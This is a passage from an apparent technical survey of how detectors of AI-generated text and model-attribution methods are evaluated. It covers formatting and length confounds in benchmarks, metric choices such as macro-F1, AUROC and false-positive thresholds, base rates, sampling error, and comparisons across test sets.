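RAID independently tested the same detectors on much more varied text. When Dugan and colleagues added extra spaces between words, the share of machine text caught fell from 44.8% to 0.1% for the HC3 detector, from 59.1% to 45.2% for the GPT-2 detector and from 70.9% to 66.1% for RADAR. The order of the detectors is the same as in the newer study.

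### Why the tokenizer matters

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it, and some tokenizers discard formatting. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps repeated spaces and line breaks, but the one in DeBERTa-v3, a similar model, reduces them all to single spaces, so the model receives the same input whether or not an abstract is wrapped.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each arXiv set and tested them on held-out texts from the same set. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.995 to 0.997, and DeBERTa's was 0.687 to 0.773. Much of RoBERTa's lead may come from line breaks, so these scores alone don't show that it is much better at recognising machine writing.

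The RoBERTa models trained on arXiv had a macro F1 of 0.333 on the four sets from outside the M4 line. A detector would get the same score by giving every text the same label when half are human. The label it uses would have an F1 of 0.667, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the other label would have an F1 of 0.

DeBERTa's low scores aren't a reliable measure of how hard the task is without line breaks. The simple words-only classifier, which doesn't use line breaks either, reached 0.88 to 0.92 on the same three sets. Wang and colleagues got 99% accuracy on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts with XLM-R, which uses the same type of tokenizer as DeBERTa. The words alone evidently reveal a lot about the source, and DeBERTa may have needed better training. Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept that a larger or better-tuned model might have scored higher.

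### What normalizing changed

Normalizing the texts before training helped RoBERTa on unfamiliar data. With training on an arXiv set, normalization raised its average macro-F1 on the four outside sets from 0.333 to 0.652.

The benefit was much smaller when averaged over all ten training sets. RoBERTa's score on held-out texts from its own set fell from 0.981 to 0.907, and its score on the other sets rose from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between the two scores shrank by a third, but mostly because the score on its own set fell. Normalizing made no real difference to DeBERTa, as one would expect.

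Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the formatting and giving less weight to training texts that were easy for the 27-feature classifier. This did worse than normalizing. Nearly every text in the arXiv sets was easy, so the lower weighting left almost nothing to learn from.

Some inherited flaws matter less. M4 includes each human abstract five times, so a random split puts copies of the same text in both the training and the test set. Keeping all the copies on the same side of the split changed the average scores by only about 0.005.

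### Surface differences that are real

A high score on surface features doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed, as GPABench2 and CHEAT show. Their human and machine abstracts have nearly the same formatting, yet the 27 features still separate them with a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.94. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace this mainly to average word length, which they consider a true difference between human and machine scientific prose. No clean-up could remove this difference without changing the words, and it is legitimate for a detector to use it. They add that even real differences in style can reverse from one setting to another, so such differences aren't always reliable.

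Formatting may also matter little on other benchmarks. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, RAID noted giveaways in its own data, such as numbered lists in machine-written recipes, and judged their effect on detection to be small. RAID's robustness tests mostly fit that judgement. When Dugan and colleagues put paragraph breaks between sentences, nine of their twelve detectors changed by less than 3 percentage points. LLMDet and Binoculars lost about 8 points, and the HC3 detector fell from 44.8% to 5.2%. However, all twelve were ready-made, and a detector trained on RAID's own texts would have more opportunity to learn their quirks.

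All ten sets contain English scientific text, and the three with the severe problem come from one line of datasets. These results are reason to distrust near-perfect scores on those three, but not to assume that every detection benchmark is as bad.

### What this means for attribution

Source attribution is less prone to this flaw. If the candidates are all language models, no class of texts comes from an old archive, and the builders can give every model the same prompt and process all the output the same way.

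The same risk arises when somebody adds new models to an old collection, and the COLING-2025 abstracts may be an example. By the percentages above, about 7,960 of SemEval-2024's machine abstracts contain a line break. COLING-2025 has over 18,000 more machine abstracts, but only about 8,070 contain one. If it kept the older texts unchanged, hardly any abstracts by the newly added models contain a line break, and someone who reused the set for attribution could partly separate older models from newer ones by this feature. This is an inference from totals, since Voznyuk and Grabovoy don't break the figures down by model.

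Length is harder to equalise than formatting. In MAABench, Ko and colleagues asked every model for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, without headings, lists or markdown, and discarded texts well outside that range. The families still differ:

| Family | Mean words | Middle 90% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 199 | 180–218 |
| GPT | 195 | 155–218 |
| Gemini | 193 | 162–226 |
| Llama | 176 | 147–214 |
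| Mistral | 162 | 114–215 |

If the only candidates were Claude and Mistral, a rule that assigned every text under 180 words to Mistral and the rest to Claude would correctly attribute about 95% of Claude's texts and more than half of Mistral's, whose median is 161 words. Its accuracy would be at least 72%. With all five families, the best rule based on length alone would be right a little under 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a rough estimate that assumes each family's word counts follow a bell curve.

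Ko and colleagues report no baseline that uses only length or only formatting. Their nine competing methods all use either word probabilities from language models or a language model's internal representation of the text. Length alone can't explain in-distribution scores above 99%, but the published results don't show how much it contributes. It has little direct influence on ATLAS, which averages its evidence over all the words in a text. The four competing methods that train a language model could more easily learn to use length.

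The length figures also pool all four versions of each family, so they don't show whether lengths changed between releases. If lengths did change, a method that had learned the old ones would lose accuracy on new versions for a reason that has little to do with style. GPT and Gemini, the families that ATLAS most often misclassified as Claude, are also the closest to Claude in average length. That may be a coincidence, since the three could resemble each other in many other ways.

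Output lengths differ much more between models in benchmarks that don't control length. Dugan and colleagues set no target length in RAID, to match ordinary use, and average output ranged from 186 tokens for GPT-3 to 404 for Llama 2. Lengths differed even more between TuringBench's generators, so a length-only baseline would be more informative there than on MAABench.

The length a model writes by default is arguably part of its style. But length depends heavily on the prompt, so an attribution method that relies on it will fail when users ask for something shorter or longer. Removing line breaks and extra spaces from a benchmark's texts is fairly safe, but replacing em dashes and curly quotes could erase habits that distinguish models.

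Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing the 27-feature score with every new detection dataset. Across their ten datasets, the score correlated strongly with how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting (rank correlation 0.94), but it didn't predict how well detectors trained on one dataset would perform on others. The same classifier would work for attribution if the labels were model names, and it doesn't need a language model.

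## Metrics, thresholds and sampling error

Even on a test set without such giveaways, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on which metric they compute and how much it could have varied by chance.

### Accuracy and the number of candidates

With K equally common candidates, guessing is right 1/K of the time, so the same accuracy means more when the list is longer. A simple correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

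corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

An accuracy of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50 with 5 candidates and (0.60 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.58 with 20.

Ko and colleagues report that Sniffer correctly attributed 47.6% of the texts in MAABench's joint test, and OTBDetector 47.9% of the essays in OpenTuringBench. Corrected for chance, Sniffer scores 0.34 with five candidates and OTBDetector 0.39 with seven. The weakest method on OpenTuringBench's mixed human and machine texts was right 15.1% of the time, or 0.01 after the same correction.

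The formula assumes that every candidate wrote the same number of texts. Suppose one of five candidates wrote 60% of them. A rule that always names that candidate has an accuracy of 60% and a corrected score of 0.50 without using the text. Replacing 1/K with the largest candidate's share, here 0.60, lowers the score to 0. The correction also doesn't account for how similar the candidates are. Adding a second version of Llama usually makes the test harder than adding an unrelated model, but either addition raises K by one.

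### Macro-F1 and the confusion matrix

The rule that always names the same candidate has a low macro-F1. Its F1 is 0.75 for that candidate and 0 for each of the other four, so the average is 0.15.

When all candidates have the same number of texts, macro-F1 stays close to accuracy unless a method overuses some labels. On MAABench's joint test, ATLAS has an accuracy of 74.3% and a macro-F1 of 74.0%. On OpenTuringBench's mixed texts, DA-MTL has an accuracy of 32.4% but a macro-F1 of only 27.1%, so it probably assigns too many texts to a few models. On the same texts, ATLAS scores 41.9% on both measures.

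Two different formulas are called macro-F1. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), Opitz and Burst call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". This reference uses the first. The second averages precision and recall over the labels, then computes a single F1 from the two averages.

Suppose a method is tested on 100 texts by GPT and 100 by Claude, and it labels 20 of the GPT texts "GPT" and everything else "Claude". For GPT, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2. For Claude, precision is 100/180, or 0.56, and recall is 1. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.52, while the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall is 0.68. Opitz and Burst prove that the gap between the two formulas can be as large as 0.5 and that they can rank classifiers differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that only the average of the F1 scores can be split into a contribution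 from each class, which makes it more useful when the classes are models that someone may want to check individually.

A confusion matrix shows which author each misattributed text was assigned to, in aggregate, which accuracy and macro-F1 do not. It is a table with a row for each true author and a column for each assigned label. The confusion matrix for ATLAS showed that it often attributed Gemini's texts to Claude.

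Researchers usually print the confusion matrix as percentages of each author's texts, so a user can't tell from it how often a given label is right. Given 100 texts by Claude and 900 by Gemini, ATLAS, at its version-shift rates, would attribute at least 92 of the Claude texts and about 292 of the Gemini texts to Claude. Only about a quarter of its "Claude" labels would be correct.

A large confusion matrix needs a large test set. With 20 candidates there are 380 possible confusions, so 400 errors would average only about one per off-diagonal cell.

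### Why AUROC doesn't supply a threshold

Detection has more measures to choose from, and they disagree more. Ko and colleagues ran four ready-made detectors on MAABench's in-distribution test: Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, ReMoDetect and IRM. ReMoDetect uses a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, and IRM compares the probabilities that a chat model and its untuned base give to the text.

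| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR (%) | FPR at 95% TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.656 | 17.3 | 95.0 |
| Binoculars | 0.711 | **26.1** | 91.3 |
| IRM | 0.739 | 18.1 | **78.3** |
| ReMoDetect | **0.773** | 17.7 | 79.0 |

A different detector does best in each column. ReMoDetect is best at ranking machine texts above human ones overall. Binoculars catches the most machine text when false positives must be rare, and IRM wrongly flags the fewest human texts when nearly all machine text must be caught.

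AUROC is the equally weighted average of TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) objects that most of this range is useless in practice, since nobody would run a detector that flags half of all human texts. It proposes a weighted AUROC, with weight proportional to exp(−kt) at an FPR of t, where k = 20 ln 2. The weight halves with every 5 percentage points of FPR, so half of the total weight falls on FPRs below 5%, compared with a twentieth in the ordinary AUROC. Random guessing scores about 0.07 on this metric, instead of 0.5.

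Weighting doesn't produce a threshold either, because both versions depend only on the order of the scores. If a detector's scores all rise by 0.3 on a new kind of text, its AUROC stays the same, but many more human texts may exceed a fixed threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa detector that had an AUROC of 0.995 on unfamiliar texts, even though its scores had shifted so far that the default threshold of 0.5 no longer suited them.

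*SENTRA* (2025) defends AUROC by arguing that choosing a threshold is a critical problem but "mostly separate" from judging a classifier's quality. The two problems are separate, but the table above shows that readers can't tell from AUROC which detector is best at a low FPR, and TPR at a fixed FPR compares classifiers just as well.

Dugan and colleagues fixed the FPR for RAID because detectors could reach the accuracies in viral reports only by flagging a similarly high share of human texts. Their results also show why the FPR must be reported with the score. On RAID, GPTZero caught 66.5% of machine texts at an FPR of 5%, while ZeroGPT caught 65.5% but couldn't get its FPR below 16.9%. A detector can have a minimum FPR like this if it gives many human texts the same top score, because no threshold can separate those texts from each other.

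### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Dugan and colleagues used RAID's own human texts to set each detector's false positive rate to 5%. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), the benchmark's public leaderboard sets a separate threshold for each kind of writing. Choosing thresholds this way makes comparisons between detectors fair, because all of them are held to the same error rate. It doesn't show how a detector would perform for a user, who has no labeled test set and must choose the threshold beforehand using other texts.

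*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measures how false positive rates (FPRs) change when thresholds set on one benchmark are used on another. It sets thresholds for eight detectors on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from one benchmark, where each detector flags between 4.75% and 5% of the human texts. With the same thresholds on DetectRL-X, the FPR ranges from 3.87% to 30.20%. A reader who saw only "TPR at 5% FPR" for the detector with the highest rate would expect it to flag one in 20 human texts, when it actually flags about six in 20. The paper's main comparison still uses thresholds taken from each test set, and the results with frozen thresholds are in an appendix.

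Text length alone can cause such a shift. Many detectors average a score over the tokens of a text, and averages vary more when there are fewer tokens. If the tokens are independent, cutting the length to a quarter doubles the standard deviation. A threshold that 1% of long human texts exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 12.2% of texts exceed it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports this theoretical figure and then shows that the false-positive rates of real detectors can rise or fall as texts get shorter. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives on 200-token texts, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human texts, while a detector based on plain log-likelihood flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false-positive rate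 back to 5%.

A better threshold can't make a weak detector accurate. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested detectors on social media messages about disasters. One of them, OSM-Det, caught 39.0% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 37.8% of human ones, hardly better than flagging messages at random. At a stricter threshold set on separate texts, it caught 10.4% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of human ones.

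The remedy is to choose the threshold on human texts that are not in the test, keep it fixed, and report the FPR it actually produces. SENTRA does something similar, tuning on web text collected before GPT-2's release, which is almost certainly human-written.

### When most flags are wrong

Even with a correct TPR and FPR, a user can't tell how many accusations will be right, because that also depends on how common machine text is. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) works through the example of a conference with 20,000 submissions, where the detector catches 80% of the authors who broke the rules on AI use and wrongly flags 1% of those who followed them.

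If 5% of the 20,000 authors broke the rules, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 violators and 190 of the 19,000 others. If only 1% did, it flags 160 violators and 198 others.

| Violators | TPR | FPR | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 800 | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 160 | 198 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 160 | 990 | 86% |

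In general, with a share π of violators, the share of flags that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For this detector at an FPR of 1%, wrong flags outnumber right ones once fewer than about 1.2% of authors break the rules.

The last row of the table slightly understates the detector's performance. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia loosen the threshold but keep the TPR at 0.80, although a looser threshold would normally raise the TPR too. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the detector caught all 200 violators, 83% of its flags would be wrong.

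Benchmarks are a misleading measure of how often a detector is right because their mix of human and machine texts is arbitrary. Excluding deliberately altered texts, RAID has 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones, so a detector that labeled every text as machine-written would be right 97% of the time.

### EvoBench's score for decline

Yu and colleagues introduced a separate metric, Evolving Model Generalization (EMG), to sum up how a detector copes with new versions of a model. They take one version as the base and subtract its AUROC from that of each other version. With μ as the mean of these changes and σ as their standard deviation,

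EMG = 100 × μ / (σ + 1)

A negative EMG means that detection got worse on average. The σ in the formula is meant to account for erratic performance, but when the EMG is negative, a larger σ improves the score by moving it closer to zero. Changes of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.041, so the EMG is −10/1.041, or about −9.6. Three changes of −0.10 have the same mean but no spread, so they give a worse score of −10.

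In practice, σ makes little difference because AUROC changes are small compared with the 1 in the denominator. EMG is therefore close to the mean change multiplied by 100, and a mean can hide a large drop. Fast-DetectGPT's EMG for the Claude Haiku family is −13.16, although its AUROC fell by 0.256 between the two Haiku releases. The formula gives −13.16 if the family also includes Claude 3 Opus, on which the AUROC was only 0.036 lower than on the base version.

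EMG also doesn't measure whether a detector works. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 on every version, so its EMG is about 0, which is better than the average EMG of 12 of the 14 detectors in EvoBench.

EMG can count instability as improvement. The detector with the best average EMG, +3.87, uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about each next word. In a separate check on text from three OpenAI models, its AUROC was 0.41 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Most of its EMG comes from the pruned versions of Llama 2, where it gained 25.1. When Yu and colleagues scored texts with Llama 2, the detector had an AUROC of 0.39 on fine-tuned versions and 0.73 on pruned ones. It went from ranking most human texts above machine texts to doing the opposite, which is a sign of instability.

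Yu and colleagues themselves recommend reporting AUROC alongside EMG. The AUROC on the base version, the mean change and the worst change would be easier to interpret.

### How many texts lie behind a number

A test set is a sample, so another sample collected in the same way would give a somewhat different score. For an AUROC of A with m machine texts and n human texts, a standard approximation of the standard error is

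SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With EvoBench's 150 texts of each class and an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.018, and the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is ±0.036. At 0.65 the margin is ±0.062. Four times as many texts would halve both.

On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. A drop of that size could easily be chance if the two sets of texts were unrelated, but the fall from 0.94 to 0.46 on peer reviews by Claude Haiku is too large to be chance. An average over all five kinds of writing is more precise, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.016 if each AUROC is near 0.90.

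These margins are wider than the differences Yu and colleagues saw when they generated texts a second time, which were mostly below 0.01. They replaced only the machine texts, whereas the margins also allow for a different choice of human texts and prompts.

Measuring a low FPR takes far more human texts than measuring AUROC. With 150 human texts, an FPR of 1% corresponds to one and a half texts. MAABench's in-distribution test has 1,997 human texts, so about 20 of them determine the threshold for 1%. The true FPR at that threshold could plausibly lie between 0.6% and 1.4%. If a detector flags none of n independent human texts, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/n. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English human texts, so its true FPR could be up to about 0.03%.

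### Differences between training runs

The results of trained methods also vary by chance between training runs. The table gives the accuracy (%) of each of Ko and colleagues' three runs per method on MAABench, and the standard deviation (SD) in percentage points.

| Method | Version shift, three runs | SD | Joint shift, three runs | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 84.4, 84.2, 84.3 | 0.08 | 74.3, 74.5, 74.0 | 0.25 |
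| Idiosyncrasies | 71.1, 72.3, 72.6 | 0.81 | 65.7, 64.9, 65.3 | 0.37 |
| DA-MTL | 71.7, 70.8, 70.7 | 0.56 | 65.8, 65.5, 63.7 | 1.16 |
| DeTeCtive | 70.1, 70.5, 71.2 | 0.56 | 62.9, 63.2, 63.9 | 0.52 |
| OTBDetector | 71.3, 68.8, 70.6 | 1.31 | 65.0, 60.9, 64.6 | 2.29 |

ATLAS's lead of about 12 points on version shift is far larger than any of this variation, but the order of the other four methods is not settled. In the first run, DA-MTL came second and OTBDetector third. In the second, Idiosyncrasies came second and OTBDetector last. With only one run per method, either DA-MTL or Idiosyncrasies could have ranked as the best of the older methods.

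Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. In a separate experiment on training size, DA-MTL scored 72.8% on version shift with the full training set, higher than in any of the three runs above. If that was a fourth run under the same conditions, including it raises the standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.97.

A small gap between two tables can reflect a difference in setup rather than noise. ATLAS scores 84.3% in the main results and 82.8% in the experiment that tests its components. This 1.5-point difference is many times the variation between runs. It arises because the component experiment used 10,000 training texts per family, while the main one used about 30,000.

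Clipping's gain of nearly 5 points in that experiment is reliable by the same standard. Giving each family its own part of the add-on, rather than sharing it all, raised accuracy by 2.2 points on version shift but only 0.8 on joint shift. Each figure appears to come from a single run per variant. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the 0.8-point gain is suggestive at best.

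### Texts that share a seed text

The margins above treat every text as independent, but benchmark texts come in groups. In MAABench's version-shift test, 15 models respond to each of 1,980 seed texts, for 29,700 texts in total. If a headline leads to bland articles, all 15 may be hard to attribute.

If the groups are ignored, ATLAS's 84.3% has a margin of ±0.4 points. With groups of 15 and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same group, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 14ρ). A correlation of 0.1 would make it ±0.6, and a perfect correlation ±1.6. Ko and colleagues don't report the correlation. In other evaluations, standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times those that ignore them, according to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations.

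The usual remedy is to resample whole groups:

1. Draw 1,980 seed texts at random from the original 1,980, allowing repeats.
2. Take all 15 machine texts for each seed text drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses test questions that each come in several paraphrases, and draws whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

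Shared texts can also make a comparison more precise. When two methods label the same texts, only those that one method gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose method A is right on 820 of 1,000 texts and method B on 800. If they labeled two unrelated sets, the margin on the 2-point difference would be ±3.4 points, so the difference could be chance. If they labeled the same set and disagreed on only 40 texts, of which A got 30 right and B got 10, the margin would be about 1.96 × (√40)/1,000, or ±1.2 points, and A would very probably be better.

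*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar example for a test with 164 programming problems. A single model's accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, but comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error of the comparison to 1 or 2 points. The reduction depends on how often the two models disagree, so one error bar per model can't in general be used for every comparison.

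A researcher comparing two methods on MAABench needs to compute the difference between them on each text and then resample whole seed texts. For AUROC, the human text should stay with the machine texts that share its seed.

These intervals describe how much ATLAS's score might vary with other headlines and the same 15 model versions, so they don't cover new models. For estimating how ATLAS will do on next year's releases, the sample size is 15 versions from only five families, however many texts each version writes.

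### What to report

For source attribution, a paper should give at least:

- the candidate set, the number of test texts by each candidate, and both plain and corrected accuracy;
- macro-F1, with its formula;
- the confusion matrix as counts, so that readers can work out the results for a different mix of authors.

For detection, it should give:

- AUROC, and TPR at an FPR chosen before the test;
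- the texts used to set the threshold, the FPR that resulted on the test set, and the number of human texts behind it;
- the share of flags that would be wrong if, say, 1% or 5% of texts were machine-written.

For either task, it should add:

- the score on each model version, including the oldest;
- the score of every training run and the amount of training text;
- the number of seed texts, and a 95% interval that keeps texts with the same seed together;
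- each method's answer or score for every text, with the text's identifier, so that later researchers can make paired comparisons without running the old methods again.

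## Comparing results obtained on different test sets

Attribution scores from different test sets can't be put into a single ranking. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution on news articles in 18 languages. The table lists its results beside those of four benchmarks from earlier sections. For the two book benchmarks, the table gives results with at least ten training books per model.

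| Benchmark | Candidates | Languages | Mean words per text | Shifts tested | Best score without a shift | Best score under one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTuringBench | 7 models, humans | English | 342–585 | temperature, model size, rewriting, kind of writing, unlisted model | F1 0.997 | 0.886 (temperature 1.0) |
| MAABench | 5 families | English | 162–199 | version, kind of writing | accuracy 99.7% | 84.3% (new versions) |
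| Multilingual news | 7 models, humans | 18 | under 512 | language | macro-F1 0.93 | 0.43 (trained on English only) |
| GhostWriteBench | 10 models | English | about 49,000 | genre, unlisted model | macro-F1 0.96 | 0.58 (unlisted models) |
| MultiGhostBench | 5 models | 6 | about 60,000 | genre, unlisted model, language | macro-F1 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–1.00 (unlisted models) |

The multilingual study has the lowest score in the sixth column, but its methods had to distinguish eight authors from short articles in 18 languages. A perfect score on MultiGhostBench requires distinguishing five models from a whole book. Correcting for chance would remove only part of that difference, because it does not account for text length or language.

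Even the number of candidates needs checking. Shetty and colleagues and *MultiGhostBench* both list 20 models for TuringBench and 7 for OpenTuringBench, but only the 20 counts humans as a model.

### Two collections of books

GhostWriteBench and MultiGhostBench should be easier to compare because the second follows the first's procedure. In both, a model outlines a book and then writes it in segments, with the outline, the previous segment and a running summary in its prompt. Both benchmarks also omit the first and last 1,500 tokens of every book, where titles and names could reveal the author.

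Results on the two collections still differ greatly. When the simple classifier based on short sequences of letters and words had to reject books by unlisted models, it scored 0.28 on GhostWriteBench and 0.98 on the English books of MultiGhostBench.

Chance may explain part of the gap, since the GhostWriteBench score had a standard deviation of 0.35 over three random splits of the data. GhostWriteBench also has ten models, while MultiGhostBench has five. Text cleaning may matter too, because Shetty and colleagues deleted all non-ASCII characters, including curly quotes and long dashes, while MultiGhostBench kept language-specific punctuation, which a classifier that counts characters could use.

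Shetty and colleagues also introduced a method, TRACE, that runs a book through a small language model and records, for each token, either how highly the model ranked it or how uncertain the model was at that point. It then measures how often one level follows another, which gives a 50-by-50 grid. TRACE attributes a new book to the model that generated the training book with the most similar grid.

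TRACE outperformed the older methods when training books were scarce. With three to five books per model, its strongest variant scored 0.67 on familiar genres and 0.49 on new ones, while the older methods scored at most 0.53 and 0.27. With ten or more, the letter-and-word classifier matched TRACE's 0.96 on familiar genres and beat it on new ones, 0.92 to 0.82.

Scores on unlisted models need particular care because a method scores there by not naming an author. GLTR, which uses only word ranks, scored 0.44 on unlisted models with few training books, the highest of the older methods, but 0 on books by listed models.

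### Which language is best to train on?

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same question when they use different test sets. La Cava and colleagues trained methods on one language and tested them on all 18. The best method scored 0.43 after training on English, 0.56 after Spanish and 0.68 after Russian. An equally large mixture of the three gave 0.72, so variety helped even without more training text. The 0.93 in the first table came from training on all 18 languages, with 18 times as much text.

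*MultiGhostBench* ran a similar experiment on books. Both studies used versions of the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, which makes their results easier to compare:

| Training language | News, macro-F1 over 18 languages | Books, macro-F1 over the other 5 languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Of the three languages, Russian gave the best results for news and the worst for books. La Cava and colleagues attribute its advantage to word endings, which carry a lot of meaning in Russian and so may help a method trained on it learn deeper patterns. That explanation should also apply to books. With only one to five training books per model, Russian and English did about equally well, at 0.61 and 0.59. Russian fell behind when the training set grew, and *MultiGhostBench* suggests that the classifier then fitted patterns specific to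 Russian.

The studies also used different generators, numbers of authors and rules for rejecting texts, so neither result shows which training language is best. Researchers should replicate a finding about training languages on a second test set before building on it.

### One benchmark, two selections

Papers that name the same benchmark may have used different parts of it. Two detection papers from 2026, *WaveDetect* and *SPADE*, report results on EvoBench. *WaveDetect* treats the probabilities of a text's words as a signal and looks for rhythms in it. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) learns two artificial prompts, one for human text and one for machine text, and checks which makes a given text more likely.

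| | WaveDetect | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash | six model families |
| Kinds of writing | news, stories, biomedical answers | stories, biomedical answers, peer reviews, "harmful" texts |
| Training data | RAID | MIRAGE |
| New detector's AUROC | 0.78–0.88 by family | 0.98 |
| Binoculars' AUROC | 0.80–0.84 by family | 0.73, 0.82 or 0.86 |

Both selections have good reasons. *WaveDetect* kept commercial families with at least three revisions to study updates. Jiang and colleagues dropped the news articles because their training data came partly from the same source. But only two kinds of writing appear in both papers.

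A detector's average score depends a lot on which kinds of text are in the test set. In one of the SPADE experiments, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.54 on the "harmful" texts, which are short, and 0.87 on peer reviews. Its average over all four kinds of text was 0.73, and would be about 0.80 without the "harmful" texts.

The benchmark itself may also have grown. *WaveDetect* lists three versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash among EvoBench's models. The 15 commercial versions in the original EvoBench paper match the GPT and Claude entries on that list, so the Gemini texts were probably added later. The multilingual dataset MULTITuDE has certainly changed. *MultiGhostBench* lists its 2023 release with 11 languages, while version 3 has 21, of which La Cava and colleagues used 18. A paper should therefore give a benchmark's version and list the parts it used.

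### One method name, several methods

The three figures for Binoculars in the SPADE column come from the same texts, but Jiang and colleagues used a different language model to supply the word probabilities each time: Qwen3-8B (0.73), Falcon-7B (0.82) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.86). The choice of model can even reverse the ranking of two detection methods. Scoring texts by the average probability of their words beat Fast-DetectGPT with Qwen (0.82 to 0.74) but lost to it with Llama (0.75 to 0.86).

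Attribution methods change in the same way when researchers rebuild them. OpenTuringBench's OTBDetector originally encoded texts with a language model called Longformer. La Cava and colleagues replaced Longformer with XLM-RoBERTa so that the detector could handle other languages. For the ATLAS paper, Ko and colleagues rebuilt OTBDetector and three other methods on the same encoder.

Using the same encoder for every method makes a comparison within one paper fairer, because no method scores higher just by having a better encoder. But the results then apply to the rebuilt methods, which may be better or worse than the originals.

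Rebuilding OTBDetector made no visible difference on OpenTuringBench's main test. The original had an F1 of 0.997, and the rebuilt version had an accuracy of 99.8% with the human class excluded. But both scores are close to the maximum, so this test would hide most differences between the two detectors.

There may be a difference on a harder task. On texts that a human began and a model continued, the best of the eleven methods in the original paper was right 23.8% of the time. The rebuilt OTBDetector was right on 30.9% of a set that also included revised texts. Part of the rise comes from dropping the human label, since a method can no longer make the mistake of calling a partly human text human. The published figures don't show whether the encoder also contributed.

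Sometimes a result reported under a familiar method's name comes from a version adapted to a different task. La Cava and colleagues turned Binoculars into an attribution method by training a small classifier on its score. The resulting method had a macro-F1 of 0.16, against 0.125 for guessing. A single score can hardly separate eight authors, so this result is little evidence of how well Binoculars detects machine text.

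### Commercial detectors

A commercial detector, like a commercial generator, can change while keeping the same name. GPTZero's score on RAID is for the version that Dugan and colleagues tested for their 2024 paper, so it can't be compared with a newer detector's score as if it measured GPTZero's current performance.

Researchers should therefore report the detector's version, as Desai and colleagues did for Pangram 4.1, and the dates of testing. They can also check for unannounced changes by saving a few hundred texts with their scores and resubmitting the texts before each new comparison. A detector normally gives the same text the same score, so even a small difference may mean that the detector has changed.

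### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to compare methods that took different tests. It gives every text a difficulty and every method an ability, both on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that a method labels a text correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the method's ability and b is the text's difficulty. The discrimination a measures how sharply the text separates stronger methods from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The table shows p for two methods on texts of three difficulties, with a = 1.

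| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Method of ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The second method is better on every kind of text. But if one paper tests the first method on texts of difficulty −1 and another tests the second method on texts of difficulty 1, the published scores are 73% and 50%, and the first method looks better.

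A program estimates the methods' abilities and the texts' difficulties from a table that shows which method was right on which text. It chooses the values that make the observed results most likely. A text that nearly every method gets right receives a low difficulty, and a method that is right where most others fail receives a high ability.

### Linking two scales

The estimates from a single test set have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the model fits equally well. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving *a* also leaves the fit unchanged. An ability of 1.2 on one test set therefore can't be compared with an ability of 0.8 on another if the model was fitted to each set separately.

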